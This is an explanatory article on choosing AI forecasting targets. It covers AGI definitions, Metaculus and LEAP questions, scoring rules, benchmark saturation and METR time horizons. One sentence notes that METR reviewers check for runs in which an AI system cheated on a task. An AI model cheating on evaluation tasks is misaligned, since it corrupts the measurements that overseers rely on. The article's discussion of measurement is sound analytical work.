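# Choosing what to forecast about AI: capabilities, societal impact, and breaking broad technologies into measurable targets

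## What a forecasting target is

AI forecasting means estimating what AI systems will be able to do, how widely people will use them, and how much the economy and society will change as a result. Governments, investors and laboratories use these estimates to decide what to prepare for and how soon. Every forecast has a target, which is the event or quantity used to judge whether the forecast was right. Forecasts with different targets can seem to contradict each other when they do not.

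An AI researcher who forecasts "AGI by 2030" and an economist who forecasts "no major effect on jobs until 2045" may both be right. AGI, artificial general intelligence, is a loose name for AI with roughly human-level ability across most domains. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report from the American policy research organization RAND, makes this point with a nearly identical example. The researcher is talking about what some system can do, perhaps only inside the company that built it, while the economist is talking about employment across a whole country. Anyone who accepts both forecasts must also believe that some fifteen years can pass between the two events, and that belief needs its own evidence.

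### Questions, proxies and scores

A vague expectation becomes a target only when someone writes resolution criteria, the rules for deciding how a forecasting question came out. The State of AI Report (2026), an annual review of the field, includes a prediction that reads in full "AGI 2027." Nobody could grade it without first choosing a definition of AGI.

The Forecasting Research Institute runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a recurring survey of experts, members of the public and superforecasters, who are people with a record of top accuracy in earlier forecasting tournaments. The AGI question in the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes an AI system that anyone can buy. The system must outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in that job,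 and running it must cost no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labor.

That is far more precise, but no instrument measures it. The question resolves "yes" if more than half of the LEAP panelists agree that such a system exists. The literal target is therefore the panel's majority opinion, which serves as a proxy, a measurable quantity that people forecast in place of the one that matters. Proxies are common in this field. The AI Futures Model, a statistical model of AI progress, originally forecast when the leading AI company would rather lose its human programmers than stop using AI for coding. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) explains that the modelers estimated this date from the "time horizon" measured by the evaluator METR. The time horizon is the length of task (in skilled human working time) that an AI system completes at a stated success rate. The model assumes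 a link between the length of test tasks that AI can complete and a company's staffing preferences.

Most forecasters answer with a probability, usually graded by the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome. The outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, and lower scores are better. Suppose a forecaster gives a 70% chance that some AI system will pass 90% on a named test by the end of the year. The score is (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if one does and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if none does. A person who answers 50% to every question always gets 0.25, as *AIA Forecaster* (2025) notes.

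The Brier score is also a "proper" scoring rule: in the definition that *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) uses, the perfect probabilistic forecast gets the best expected score. A little algebra shows why. If the true chance of the event is *q*, the expected score is

(*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*).

The first term is zero only when *p* equals *q*, so exaggerating worsens the expected score. If the true chance is 60%, a forecaster who says 60% can expect a score of 0.24, and one who says 100% can expect 0.40. The second term depends only on the event, so skill can't remove it, and scores on different sets of questions can't be compared directly.

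When a forecasting question asks for a date or a quantity, the answer is a spread of probabilities, often with conditions attached. If AGI, as LEAP defines it, arrives before 2100, the median LEAP expert gives it a 25% chance of arriving by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. The median expert gives an 80% chance that it arrives before 2100. Multiplying 50% by 80% gives about a 40% chance of AGI by 2050, so the chance reaches 50% somewhat later than that. This is a rough calculation, since medians of separate answers do not strictly combine.

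### Who produces the forecasts

In a survey, researchers ask many people the same questions at one time. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI venues. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* is part of a yearly survey series open to anyone. In a panel such as LEAP, researchers question the same people repeatedly to see how their views change. Tournament organizers score many forecasters on the same questions and identify superforecasters by their scores. On platforms such as Metaculus, users post forecasts and revise them in response to news; Anthony's question *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) has been open there for years. In prediction markets, traders bet on outcomes and the price serves as the forecast. Some forecasters fit a model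 to a measured trend and extend it. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) combine several such models with their own judgment.

| Source | What has to happen | Central date |
|---|---|---|
| Grace and colleagues, survey, autumn 2023 | Unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers | 2047 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, LEAP experts, April–May 2026 | Most panelists agree that AI on the market beats strong professionals at non-physical work | 2050, if before 2100 |
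| Anthony, Metaculus, October 2025 | A developer builds, tests and publicly announces a "general AI system" | 2033 |
| AI Futures Project, yearly survey, 2025 round | AI is better than humans at every cognitive task | 2030 |
| Lifland and colleagues, trend models and judgment, November 2026 | An AI company would rather lose all its human researchers than its AI ones | 2027 |

No two rows share a target. The first and fourth are both called high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), but only one includes physical work. The people in the first row also answered three years before those in the last, which matters a good deal in this field. Forecasting platforms also need concrete criteria. Sarma and colleagues argue that these criteria narrow the target and so probably make the platforms' dates earlier.

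Differences in definition do not explain the whole spread. Lifland and colleagues also forecast AI that is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks and can automate all white-collar work, and they give it a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028. This target requires more skill than LEAP's, yet their date is far earlier. Some of the difference may come from LEAP's cost limit, its need for a majority of panelists, and new evidence that appeared in the months between the two forecasts, but most of it looks like disagreement about the speed of progress.

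AI systems now produce forecasts too. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, several were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters by July 2026 on ForecastBench, the institute's running test of forecasting skill. Good Judgment, a firm that sells superforecasters' work, objects in *Not So Fast* that the human side of the comparison dates from 2024. By November, Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* put AI forecasters level with or ahead of the best humans on traditional questions, but behind top superforecasters on conditional ones, which ask how likely one event is if another happens. A team of superforecasters costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks. As AI makes forecasts cheaper, choosing the question becomes a larger part of the difficulty.

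### Capability, deployment and impact

Sarma and colleagues sort what people forecast into three stages. The first is capability, when some system can do a task, most likely inside the company that developed it. The second is deployment, when companies build the capability into widely used products or workflows, before broad effects appear. The third is societal transformation, when AI measurably affects productivity, labor markets, national security or geopolitics on a significant scale. A forecast may therefore target capability, deployment or impact. The AI Futures Project mixes these targets in a single questionnaire, with questions on test scores, revenue (a proxy for use) and how prominent AI is in the public mind.

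Computer scientists mostly forecast the first stage and economists the last, which explains the two forecasts at the start. The length of the gaps between stages is a separate empirical question, and the slow spread of electricity through factories may be a poor guide to how fast software spreads.

The boundaries between these stages are not always clear. LEAP's AGI is a capability target that partly concerns deployment, because the system has to be on sale at a tolerable price, though nobody has to buy it. A capability can also matter before it is widely deployed. A system that is very good at breaking into computers can do serious harm even if only a few people use it, so Sarma and colleagues tie safety and security measures to the first stage, and labor and education policy to the economic effects.

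Some frameworks add inputs as a fourth kind of target, such as the computation used to train a model, or the hardware and energy behind it. Officials can observe and administer a computing threshold more easily than a capability threshold. Sarma and colleagues mention the idea only in a footnote, as a supplementary rule of thumb. The same input can yield different capabilities, developers can arrange their training to stay under a threshold, and companies often keep the figures private.

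Language models drafted most of the RAND report's prose, as its human researchers disclose, so its figures need checking against their sources. It correctly cites Grace and colleagues for even odds of HLMI by 2047 and of "full automation of labor" by 2116, but it wrongly says that the second target requires economic deployment as well as capability. That would make the 69-year gap a measure of the lag between capability and deployment. Grace and colleagues told respondents to "Think feasibility, not adoption" for both questions, so both are capability targets, one for all tasks and the other for all occupations. Anyone who believes that machines can do every task better and more cheaply should expect the occupations to follow quickly.

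Grace and colleagues call the gap surprising and do not claim to know its cause. Respondents asked about occupations had first considered four particular ones, including surgeon and truck driver, which may have changed their expectations. Some may have taken adoption into account despite the instruction. The 2016 and 2022 rounds of the survey also found a gap of more than sixty years, so it is not specific to one sample. The form of the question also affects forecasts of the same target. People who named the year in which HLMI would reach a given probability put the 50% point 17 years away, while people who gave probabilities for fixed years put it 34 years away.

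### What forecasters wanted to know in 2020

In *Forecasting AI Progress*, Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues (2020) used the Delphi technique to find out which questions about AI forecasting most needed work. In this technique, experts answer separately, see a summary of everyone's answers and then respond again. Of 32 experts invited, 15 took part: five from universities, four from industry, four from nonprofits and two from government. In the first round, they proposed questions and methods. In the second, 12 of them rated the resulting list from 1 to 5 for importance and feasibility, and could skip items.

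Three of the questions are directly relevant to choosing a target. The table gives the mean rating for each, with the standard deviation (a measure of how widely the ratings spread) and the number of raters in brackets.

| Question | Importance | Feasibility |
|---|---|---|
| Which questions or targets matter for practical, near-term decisions? | 4.48 (0.70; 11) | 3.83 (0.61; 9) |
| How can forecasters decompose abstract AI technologies into targets that are easier to forecast? | 4.11 (0.70; 11) | 3.64 (0.67; 11) |
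| Should forecasters focus on capabilities or on impact? | 3.42 (1.50; 9) | 2.69 (1.33; 8) |
| Average over all questions | 3.83 | 3.35 |

Targets for near-term decisions ranked third in importance on the entire list, behind validating forecasts and using them to inform decision makers. Their mean importance rating was 0.65 points above the average, a clear margin even with so few raters, since the standard error was roughly 0.2 points (the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of raters).

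The rating for capabilities versus impact is only 0.4 below the average, with a standard error of 0.5, so it is weak evidence that experts thought the question minor. The standard deviation of 1.5 on a five-point scale is more informative, because it means some raters marked the question high and others low. Gruetzemacher and colleagues did not ask for reasons. Perhaps some raters saw no general answer, because the better target depends on what the forecast is for.

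They also suspected that self-selection had skewed the sample, since practitioners seemed overrepresented among respondents. The broadest question on the list, "What are the most important forecasting targets?", received no rating because the organizers accidentally left it off the scoring sheet.

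## What makes a target good

In 2018 Allan Dafoe, a political scientist at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, listed six properties he wanted in AI forecasting targets. The best-known AGI forecasts all use targets that lack at least one of them.

### Dafoe's requirements

A good target is first of all relevant, meaning that reaching it should indicate something that matters to the people who use the forecast, such as a threat to the jobs of a large group of workers or a technical step that makes much more powerful systems possible.

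The target should also be an accurate indicator of that larger event. If the event has happened or is close, someone should almost certainly have reached the target, and if not, almost certainly no one should have. Gaming makes the target less accurate because it lets developers reach it when the event isn't close. Suppose forecasters give the larger event a 20% chance, and developers reach the target in 95% of the cases where the event is close and 5% of the cases where it is not. News that a developer has reached the target then raises the probability of the event to 83%. If tuning systems to the test increases the 5% to 40%, the same news raises the probability only to 37%. People who bet on a question can also game it by exploiting the letter of its rules, which Astral Codex Ten complains happens constantly on prediction markets.

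Dafoe's third property is that the target be well specified, meaning unambiguous and publicly observable. Under a test from Philip Tetlock, the psychologist whose tournaments first identified superforecasters, a question is well specified if a clairvoyant who can see the whole future could answer it without asking for clarification. Dafoe accepted objective measurements, and also subjective verdicts where the judges would probably agree.

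Dafoe also wanted outcomes that are uncertain in the near term. A question can resolve soon and still be uninformative. For example, "Will any AI company release a new model next year?" has an almost certain answer, so we would learn little from the outcome. We learn more on average when the probability is closer to 50%. The result of a 50% event carries one bit of information, while the result of a 1% event carries 0.08 bits on average. Dafoe made an exception for events that most people dismiss as unlikely. Someone who gives such an event a middling chance has good reason to pose the question.

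Short horizons also matter because it takes hundreds of resolved questions to tell a good forecaster from a slightly worse one, and nobody will collect that many results on questions that resolve in 2050. Suppose the true chance of each event is 70%. A forecaster who always says 70% beats one who always says 60% by an average of 0.01 on the Brier score, but the gap on a single question has a standard deviation of about 0.09. It takes roughly 340 independent questions for the average gap to reach twice its standard error.

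That makes the fifth property important. Dafoe wanted success on near-term questions to be a sign of success on long-term ones, which is more likely when both depend on the same lasting causes. The price of computing next year probably depends on such causes, while the month in which a particular company announces a product probably does not. Finally, targets should be informative as a set. Ten questions that all depend on one company's next model provide little more information than one question.

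### Rigor and relevance

It is hard for one target to meet all of these criteria. Questions that will resolve beyond dispute next year are seldom the ones decision makers most need answered. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) call this a trade-off between rigor and relevance, and concede that it underlies the old complaint that forecasting tournaments are games of trivial pursuits.

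Their remedy is a portfolio in which some questions are easy to resolve but of doubtful relevance and others are plainly relevant but hard to resolve. In one of their examples, the long-run scenario is that rapid AI progress causes major dislocation in white-collar labor markets by about 2040. In 2015, experts looked for early warning signs that would correlate strongly with this scenario and weakly with each other, and they nominated three. Each sign can resolve objectively within a few years, but its correlation with the scenario rests on the experts' hunches, and nobody can check it until the scenario's outcome is known.

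Karger and colleagues also propose "reciprocal scoring," a way to score forecasts of distant events without waiting for the outcome. Organizers randomly divide proven forecasters into teams, and each team predicts the other's median forecast. The teams get their scores within days, even on a question about 2050. If each team expects the other to study the question carefully, its best strategy is to do the same. Teams could also match each other by colluding or by both settling on a lazy guess, so organizers have to write rules that make those strategies impractical.

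Scores of this kind correlate highly with ordinary accuracy scores, at least in the short run, where forecasters need them least. If capable forecasters all share a mistaken assumption about AI, both teams will score well despite being wrong. Karger and colleagues call the method a silver standard and would trust it only where it has been shown to reduce noise or bias or to predict objective outcomes.

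The LEAP survey of April and May 2026 was a portfolio of this sort. Alongside its question about AGI before 2100, the Forecasting Research Institute asked for the longest software task that an AI system would complete with 80% success by the end of 2026, as measured by METR. The record was an hour and a half when the survey opened. The median expert forecast 3.4 hours and the median superforecaster 3.5. On May 8, three days before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. The question was about as rigorous as AI questions get, yet most of the progress that panelists expected by December had happened within weeks of the survey's opening.

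### Rewriting "AGI by 2035"

The prediction "AGI 2027" in the State of AI Report has the opposite fault. Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* ("Will the AGI 2027 prediction be graded?"), points out that it is the only one of the report's nine predictions for the coming year without a definition. When the report grades itself, it sensibly requires a prediction with several conditions to meet all of them, not just the easiest, but this rule doesn't help grade a prediction that has none.

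The table shows, one decision at a time, how to turn the similar claim "AGI by 2035" into something a stranger could grade. Other choices would be just as defensible at every step, but they would also lose something.

| Decision | Wording it adds | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| Say what AGI means | An AI system does non-physical work as well as a strong professional | Physical work, and the view that general intelligence means learning new jobs rather than doing known ones |
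| Fix the comparison | It matches 90th-percentile professionals on 90% of tasks drawn from 50 occupations | Every other occupation, and the last 10% of tasks, which may be the ones that keep people employed |
| Say who must have it | The system is on general sale | Systems that a company or government keeps to itself |
| Limit the cost | It costs at most five times the professionals' pay | Expensive systems that are still worth running, for instance to do AI research |
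| Name the evidence | A named testing body publishes the result, using graders who do not know whose work they are reading | Any system that nobody tests |
| Fix the date | Publication comes before January 1, 2036 | A system that arrives in late 2035 and gets its results in 2036 |
| Plan for failure | If the testing body closes, three named experts decide by majority | Independence from anyone's opinion |

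"By 2035" could mean by the start of that year or by the end, so the question should give an exact date. The full question now reads: "Before January 1, 2036, will the testing body publish a result in which an AI system on general sale matches 90th-percentile professionals on at least 90% of tasks drawn from 50 non-physical occupations, at no more than five times their pay?" The rules on blind grading and the three experts go in the detailed resolution criteria.

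Adding conditions to a forecasting question can make it clear enough to resolve but change the event being forecast. Suppose a forecaster gives a 50% chance that some system will have the ability by 2035. If it does, she gives an 80% chance that it will also be on sale at an acceptable price, and if it is, a 60% chance that the testing body will have run the test and published the result. Her forecast for a question that requires all three should be 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.6, or 24%. A newspaper that reports this as a "24% chance of AGI by 2035" understates her 50% by more than half, even though she answered the question correctly.

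Protecting a target against gaming can also make it less observable. A developer who knows the 50 occupations can train a system for those and neglect the rest. The testing body can keep its tasks secret, but then the public has to trust the result without being able to check it.

### The Metaculus questions

Question writers on Metaculus made these choices years ago, and the results show how far a headline can drift from its criteria. The introduction to Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised* describes a machine that can do the same general-purpose reasoning and problem solving as humans. The criteria are four tests for a single system:

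- It passes a Turing test (conversing well enough for judges to take it for a person) of the type that would win the silver medal of the Loebner Prize, a chatbot contest.
- It scores at least 90% on a robust set of Winograd schemas, which are short puzzles about what a pronoun refers to.
- It reaches the 75th percentile of students on the mathematics section of the SAT, the American college entrance exam, working from images of the pages and having trained on fewer than ten such exams.
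- It learns the 1980s video game *Montezuma's Revenge* and explores all 24 rooms after less than 100 hours of play.

The question's four tests set what its author calls "an arguably somewhat lower bar" than another Metaculus question on the subject. Readers who saw only the forecast could easily miss that. The Decoder, which covered the forecast when it stood at January 2026, wrote that such a system should be able to do "all the tasks that a typical college graduate can easily perform." The criteria require only that it pass four tests a typical graduate can do, not that it do everything a typical graduate can.

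In February 2026, Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* relayed a count by Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about AI, in which models had reportedly met three of the four criteria, all but the video game. By that count, GPT-4.5 met the criterion for the Turing test, GPT-3 for the Winograd schemas and GPT-4 for the SAT. These are three different models, but the question requires one system that meets all four criteria.

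The criteria are also too strict in ways that have little to do with intelligence. Today's leading models have very probably trained on more than ten SAT exams, and their developers rarely disclose enough about training data for anyone to check. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (Telling the Future, 2026) observes that language models can now solve important open problems in mathematics. Such a model could still fail the high school mathematics test because it had trained on too many SAT exams.

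A borrowed standard can also disappear. A separate Metaculus question, *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal* (2021), closed in March 2025 with the verdict "Ambiguous." The AGI question can still be resolved because it requires only a test of the type that would win the medal, but its judges have to imagine what would have won.

Anthony's question on the platform replaces these tests with harder ones. Its Turing test lasts two hours, allows images and audio, and has judges who try to expose the machine. The system must average 90% on a broad question-and-answer benchmark, with at least 75% in every subject, and solve 90% of a set of interview-level programming problems on the first attempt. It must also be able to assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4, or an equivalent, given suitable robotic hardware and written instructions.

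The model car requirement makes the target broader and, for some purposes, worse. A system that could do all office work but could not control a robot would upend the labor market without meeting the definition. In a copy of the page from August 2025, Anthony's question had 1,741 forecasters and a median date of July 2032, and the middle half of the probability was between November 2027 and December 2041. Part of that range may reflect uncertainty about robot hands, in addition to uncertainty about AI in general.

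Both questions can resolve on a "confident credible statement" by the developers that their system meets the criteria, without a demonstration. This is convenient, but an AI company has commercial reasons to make such a statement. If the claim is disputed on the easier question, the author and two AI experts chosen by the author decide by majority vote. On the harder question, such a vote can be enough by itself to resolve the question.

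Whether even the tougher criteria amount to AGI is a matter of opinion. A Manifold market, *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak*, stood at 76% "yes" with only seven traders. It resolves according to whether its creator feels comfortable using the term AGI for the system that meets those criteria.

### LEAP's question and the use of judges

LEAP defines AGI directly as professional-level performance across all mainly non-physical occupations, rather than by a borrowed test. It fixes the human standard at 2025 levels, so the bar does not rise as professionals improve with AI's help. Superforecasters and experts give the same median probability that AGI will arrive before 2100. If it does, the superforecasters' median year is 2047 and the experts' is 2050.

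The definition requires a system to outperform strong professionals in every such occupation, so a single occupation where AI lags can delay the date by years after AI has overtaken people in the rest. Substantial change in office work will therefore probably begin well before AI meets LEAP's definition of AGI.

A footnote in the Forecasting Research Institute's post on the survey gives a second definition, under which AGI arrives in the first year that a commercial system outperforms "the top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks." This is harder to meet in that the system has to beat the best person and not just the 90th percentile, but easier in that there is no cost limit and no need to succeed in every occupation. A system could meet either definition and fail the other, and the post does not reconcile them. The longer definition is the better guide to what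 the 2050 forecast refers to, because the main text presents it with the question and the majority rule.

Since no instrument measures either version, the institute relies on the panel's vote. Such judges are useful where no official source exists. *AI safety forecasting questions*, a list that the funder Open Philanthropy commissioned, proposes a "resolution council" to make subjective rulings in those cases. One question on the list is when at least 15% of US patents will be for designs generated mainly by AI. Nobody publishes that figure, but a council could investigate and estimate it.

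The list treats the automation of labor in a similar way. It measures how many fewer hours people would have to work in the year of resolution to produce what they produced in 2023, or close substitutes. By this measure, perhaps 95% of the secretarial work of 1960 has gone, because people now type their own letters. The compilers expect that answering such a question could take a small research project.

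A council is much less useful when the judges would know no more than the forecasters. The list includes a question about the risk of human extinction from the first training run ten times the size of GPT-4's. A council could give a number, but the compilers note that this would rather defeat the point, since the council would not necessarily have better information. They call the line between resolvable and unresolvable questions "fairly arbitrary," and in practice it depends on how much work the judges will do.

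LEAP's AGI question falls between these cases. If AI systems outperform professionals everywhere, there will be plenty of evidence, and most informed people should notice. But the institute has planned LEAP's surveys only through 2028, and the median forecast is for 2050, so a forecaster has to guess who will vote on whether AGI has arrived, or whether anyone will. The voters may also have made forecasts themselves, and a panelist who forecast 2030 would have a slight incentive to vote that year that AGI has arrived.

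### The reporting error of 2025

Resolving a question by vote also changes what the forecast means. In an earlier question, from 2025, the institute gave LEAP panelists three scenarios for AI in 2030, with slow, moderate and rapid progress. It reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of the rapid one. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) quotes the actual question: "At the end of 2030, what percent of LEAP panelists will choose" each scenario as the best match? The 23% was therefore a predicted share of votes, not the probability of rapid progress.

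titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, separates three questions that the report had run together:

1. How likely is rapid progress?
2. How likely is "rapid" to be the panel's most common choice?
3. What share of panelists will choose "rapid"?

The report's main text gave the results as answers to question 1, a footnote described question 2, and panelists had received question 3.

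The answers can differ a lot. For example, a respondent might give rapid progress a 23% chance. She might also think the panel has a 90% chance of mostly choosing "rapid" if progress is rapid, and a 20% chance if it is not. Her answer to question 2 should then be 0.23 × 0.9 + 0.77 × 0.2, or about 36%.

The best answer to question 3 even depends on the scoring rule. Suppose about 86% of panelists would choose "rapid" in a world of rapid progress and about 20% in any other. The institute used squared error, so a respondent should give the average of the two figures, weighted by the probability of each world, which is about 35%. If it had used absolute error, she should give the more likely figure, 20%.

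The calculation can also be done in reverse, and the result is more troubling. If experts answered question 3 correctly, their answer of 23% implies that they gave rapid progress a chance of only about 5% if they held those same views about the panel, or 23% if they thought the panel infallible. Readers can't tell from the published number which chance the experts had in mind.

It is also unclear whether respondents answered the question as written. The question and its scenario descriptions ran to three and a half pages, and at least one superforecaster on the panel later said he had misread it. Even with such long descriptions, respondents may have disagreed about what the scenarios meant. One critic put the chance of even the "slow" scenario by 2030 at well under 0.1%, because it included household robots that make coffee and load dishwashers. An author of the institute's report replied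 that some people thought the slow scenario had already happened.

The institute corrected its text, which now says that the average expert thinks 23% of panelists will choose the rapid scenario. It defended the design by arguing that it can score predictions of a vote but not answers to a plain question about "rapid progress", because people may still disagree in 2030 about what happened. It also argued that the panel's collective judgment deserves more trust than any one member's. Ezra Karger of the institute gave the example of a panelist who will call progress rapid whatever happens but can still usefully predict what his peers will say.

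titotal accepts the case for scoreable questions but replies that one number cannot separate a person's view of AI from that person's view of the panel. Someone who says 50% might trust the panel completely and think rapid progress an even bet, or might think the panel votes at random. The remedy is to ask separately for the person's own probability, the panel's likely verdict, and the share of panelists who would agree if the person turned out to be right. That would make a long survey longer, but it would recover the belief that most readers want to know about. Karger also objected that the error had no large effect on the report's main findings. titotal grants that this was one question of 18, though it was among the few about AI progress in general, and so the sort of figure that people quote.

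The 2026 AGI question is better designed because it asks directly for the probability that a majority of the panel will agree. But the heading above the results in the Forecasting Research Institute's post gives 2050 as the experts' median date for AGI, without mentioning the panel or that the date assumes AGI arrives this century. The text below the heading includes both.

### Whether to give up the vague terms

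Some AI forecasters would drop "AGI" and "transformative AI" as targets. AGI has no agreed test, and the term emphasizes generality when what matters is how capable a system is, and at what. Transformative AI means AI that brings about a change on the scale of the industrial revolution. Oddly, whether a system meets that definition can depend on what people invent after it. Suppose one year's AI would transform the economy within ten years if progress then stopped, but the next year's AI would do it in one. The later system causes the transformation, so the earlier one doesn't count as transformative, even though it would have been enough.

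More demanding terms such as high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) have a different fault. HLMI requires machines to do *every* task better and more cheaply than people, which will probably happen after the events we most need to prepare for. On this view, forecasters should predict specific capabilities, in what order they will appear and how far apart.

Replacing a vague question with a precise one does not remove the difficulty. Suppose someone wants to know how long researchers have to make AI safe, and instead forecasts when AI will be able to replace 99% of the jobs that people now do entirely remotely. They still have to estimate how that date relates to the deadline for safety work, and this second forecast may be as uncertain as the first. Precision can also lead people to spend effort on details that matter little to the original question. The date depends heavily on the last 1%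 of remote jobs, some of which may stay with people for reasons that have little to do with the deadline, such as laws that require a responsible human or clients who want one.

A second forecast is indeed necessary, but the vague term requires one too. Someone who forecasts "transformative AI" directly combines the two forecasts privately, so nobody else can see which one affects the answer more. This may not matter for one person planning a career, but it matters when a researcher averages survey answers, because two people who both say 2035 may have different events in mind.

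Respondents can also differ on points that no definition of AGI covers. Some may assume that no catastrophe comes first, or that governments will not slow development. Some report their own impression, while others adjust it towards what experts think. A survey can settle each of these points by adding a sentence to the question, and the question loses little relevance.

The trouble with the last 1% depends partly on where the question writer sets the threshold. LEAP's threshold of 90% of tasks allows for work that people will keep for legal or personal reasons. Applying it to every occupation removes some of that allowance, because such work may make up more than 10% of the tasks in a few jobs.

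## Measures of AI capability

Forecasters who want a measurable target instead of "AGI" will probably choose a single benchmark score, METR's time horizon, or an index that combines many benchmarks. The choice largely determines how far ahead they can usefully forecast. It also matters whether a system that does well on the measure does equally well at real work, and AI companies began publishing detailed data on this in 2026.

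### Benchmark scores

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI systems. Scores on a benchmark tend to follow an S-curve. At first nearly every task is too hard, so a better system scores only slightly higher. Then systems become able to solve many of the tasks at about the same time, and scores climb quickly. Near the top, only the hardest tasks remain, along with any whose official answers are wrong. The benchmark is then saturated, meaning the best systems score so high that researchers can no longer use it to distinguish between them.

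The curve of benchmark scores depends on which questions the organizers chose as well as on AI progress. Humanity's Last Exam consists of 2,500 expert-level questions in subjects from mathematics to the humanities. Its developers built it because models were scoring above 90% on popular tests, according to *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026). Nearly 1,000 experts contributed questions, and according to the University of Sydney (2026), the organizers rejected any that a leading AI model could already answer.

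That filter guaranteed low scores at the start. The best model in *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), which introduced the benchmark, scored 8%. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 74.2% for Claude Fable 5.2 with tools. The rise probably overstates how much the models themselves improved. Tools account for some of it, and even a system no better than the ones used as filters would get some questions right on another try, because a model can miss a question it is able to answer.

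Forecasters who extend a curve like this often convert the score *p* to log-odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), because this turns a logistic S-curve into a straight line. Between the two results, the log-odds rose from −2.44 to 1.06 in about 22 months, or 0.16 a month. At that rate, the score would pass 90% in seven months and 95% in twelve. A straight line through the raw scores would pass 90% in five months and exceed the maximum of 100% in nine. Two points are far too few for a serious forecast, but they show how much the assumed shape of the curve affects forecasts near the maximum score.

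Errors in the answer key can also put the ceiling below 100%. The *Humanity's Last Exam* paper cites a finding by the research organization FutureHouse that about 30% of the benchmark's chemistry and biology answers are likely wrong. If so, a system would have to reproduce many of the mistakes to score 95% on those questions.

Contamination occurs when test questions and their answers get into a model's training data, usually because someone posted them online, so the model can recall an answer without working it out. Sarma and colleagues report that researchers have documented contamination across widely used tests, and that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release. They recommend tests with new questions every month, tests that generate their questions at the moment of use, and private tests under strict access controls. New questions make contamination less likely,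 but they create a different problem for forecasters because scores can change when one month's questions are harder than another's.

A benchmark score is therefore a good forecasting target for the next year or so but a poor one for the next decade. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* notes that nobody can forecast the test scores of AI systems in 2035 because nobody has yet written tests hard enough to challenge them.

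Whether a benchmark looks saturated also depends on how strictly its organizers score it. Suppose a model has a 97% chance of being right on each attempt at a question, and its errors are independent. If it answers each question once, it will score about 97% and the benchmark will look nearly saturated. If the organizers require five correct answers in a row, it will score only about 86% (0.97⁵). If all its errors fell on the same few questions, this requirement would barely lower its score.

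*Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) describes a strict target, the most difficult benchmark on which a model scores 100%. Its mathematics tests range from single arithmetic operations to high school problems. A model can only score 100% if the answer key is right, so the researchers had to revise the old benchmarks before using them. Someone who wants to know when AI can work without human review would learn more from a forecast of this measure than from a forecast of average scores.

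### Time horizons

METR proposed the time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) to track progress over a longer period than a single benchmark can cover. The paper argues that individual benchmarks cannot meaningfully compare models as far apart as GPT-2, from 2019, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from 2025. METR combined easy and hard tasks from several sources and measured them all by how long people took to complete them. The shortest took about a second and the longest many hours.

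METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* uses tasks mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with results that a program can check. METR pays professionals with about five years' experience to do each task as fast as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the AI system. The task's length is the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, so if one person takes an hour and another takes four, it counts as a two-hour task. Where METR has no reliable timings, it uses expert estimates or times from its own quality checks.

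METR then runs the AI system six times on each task, and reviewers look for runs in which it cheated. The last step is to fit a logistic curve that relates success to the logarithm of task length, which Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* also describes. One way to write the curve is

*P* = 1/(1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*),

where *P* is the predicted chance of success on a task that takes a person time *t*. When *t* equals *h*, *P* is one half, so *h* is the 50% horizon. The slope *b* sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. In log-odds, the curve is a straight line:

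ln(*P*/(1 − *P*)) = −*b*(ln *t* − ln *h*).

The horizon for any other success rate *p* is *h* × ((1 − *p*)/*p*)^(1/*b*). For 80%, (1 − *p*)/*p* is one quarter, so if *b* is 1, a system with a 12-hour horizon at 50% has a 3-hour horizon at 80%.

Real slopes can be much flatter. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports that the model's horizon is 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% and 27 minutes at 80%, which implies a *b* of about 0.58. With that slope, a model with a 12-hour horizon at 50% would have a horizon of only 67 minutes at 80%.

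The difference grows at higher success rates. A 12-hour horizon at 50% corresponds to about 7 minutes at 99% if *b* is 1, and to about 17 seconds if *b* is 0.58. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons, because it would need many more very short tasks and a few broken ones could distort the result. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Gary Marcus objects that the main weakness of these systems is reliability, which a graph of 50% success doesn't measure. METR replies that the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at similar rates, and it expects horizons at higher success rates to do the same.

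A model with a 50% success rate can still be reliable on some tasks and consistently fail others. Among tasks that take people 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. A user who learned which tasks it reliably completes could get a success rate well above 50% by giving it only those.

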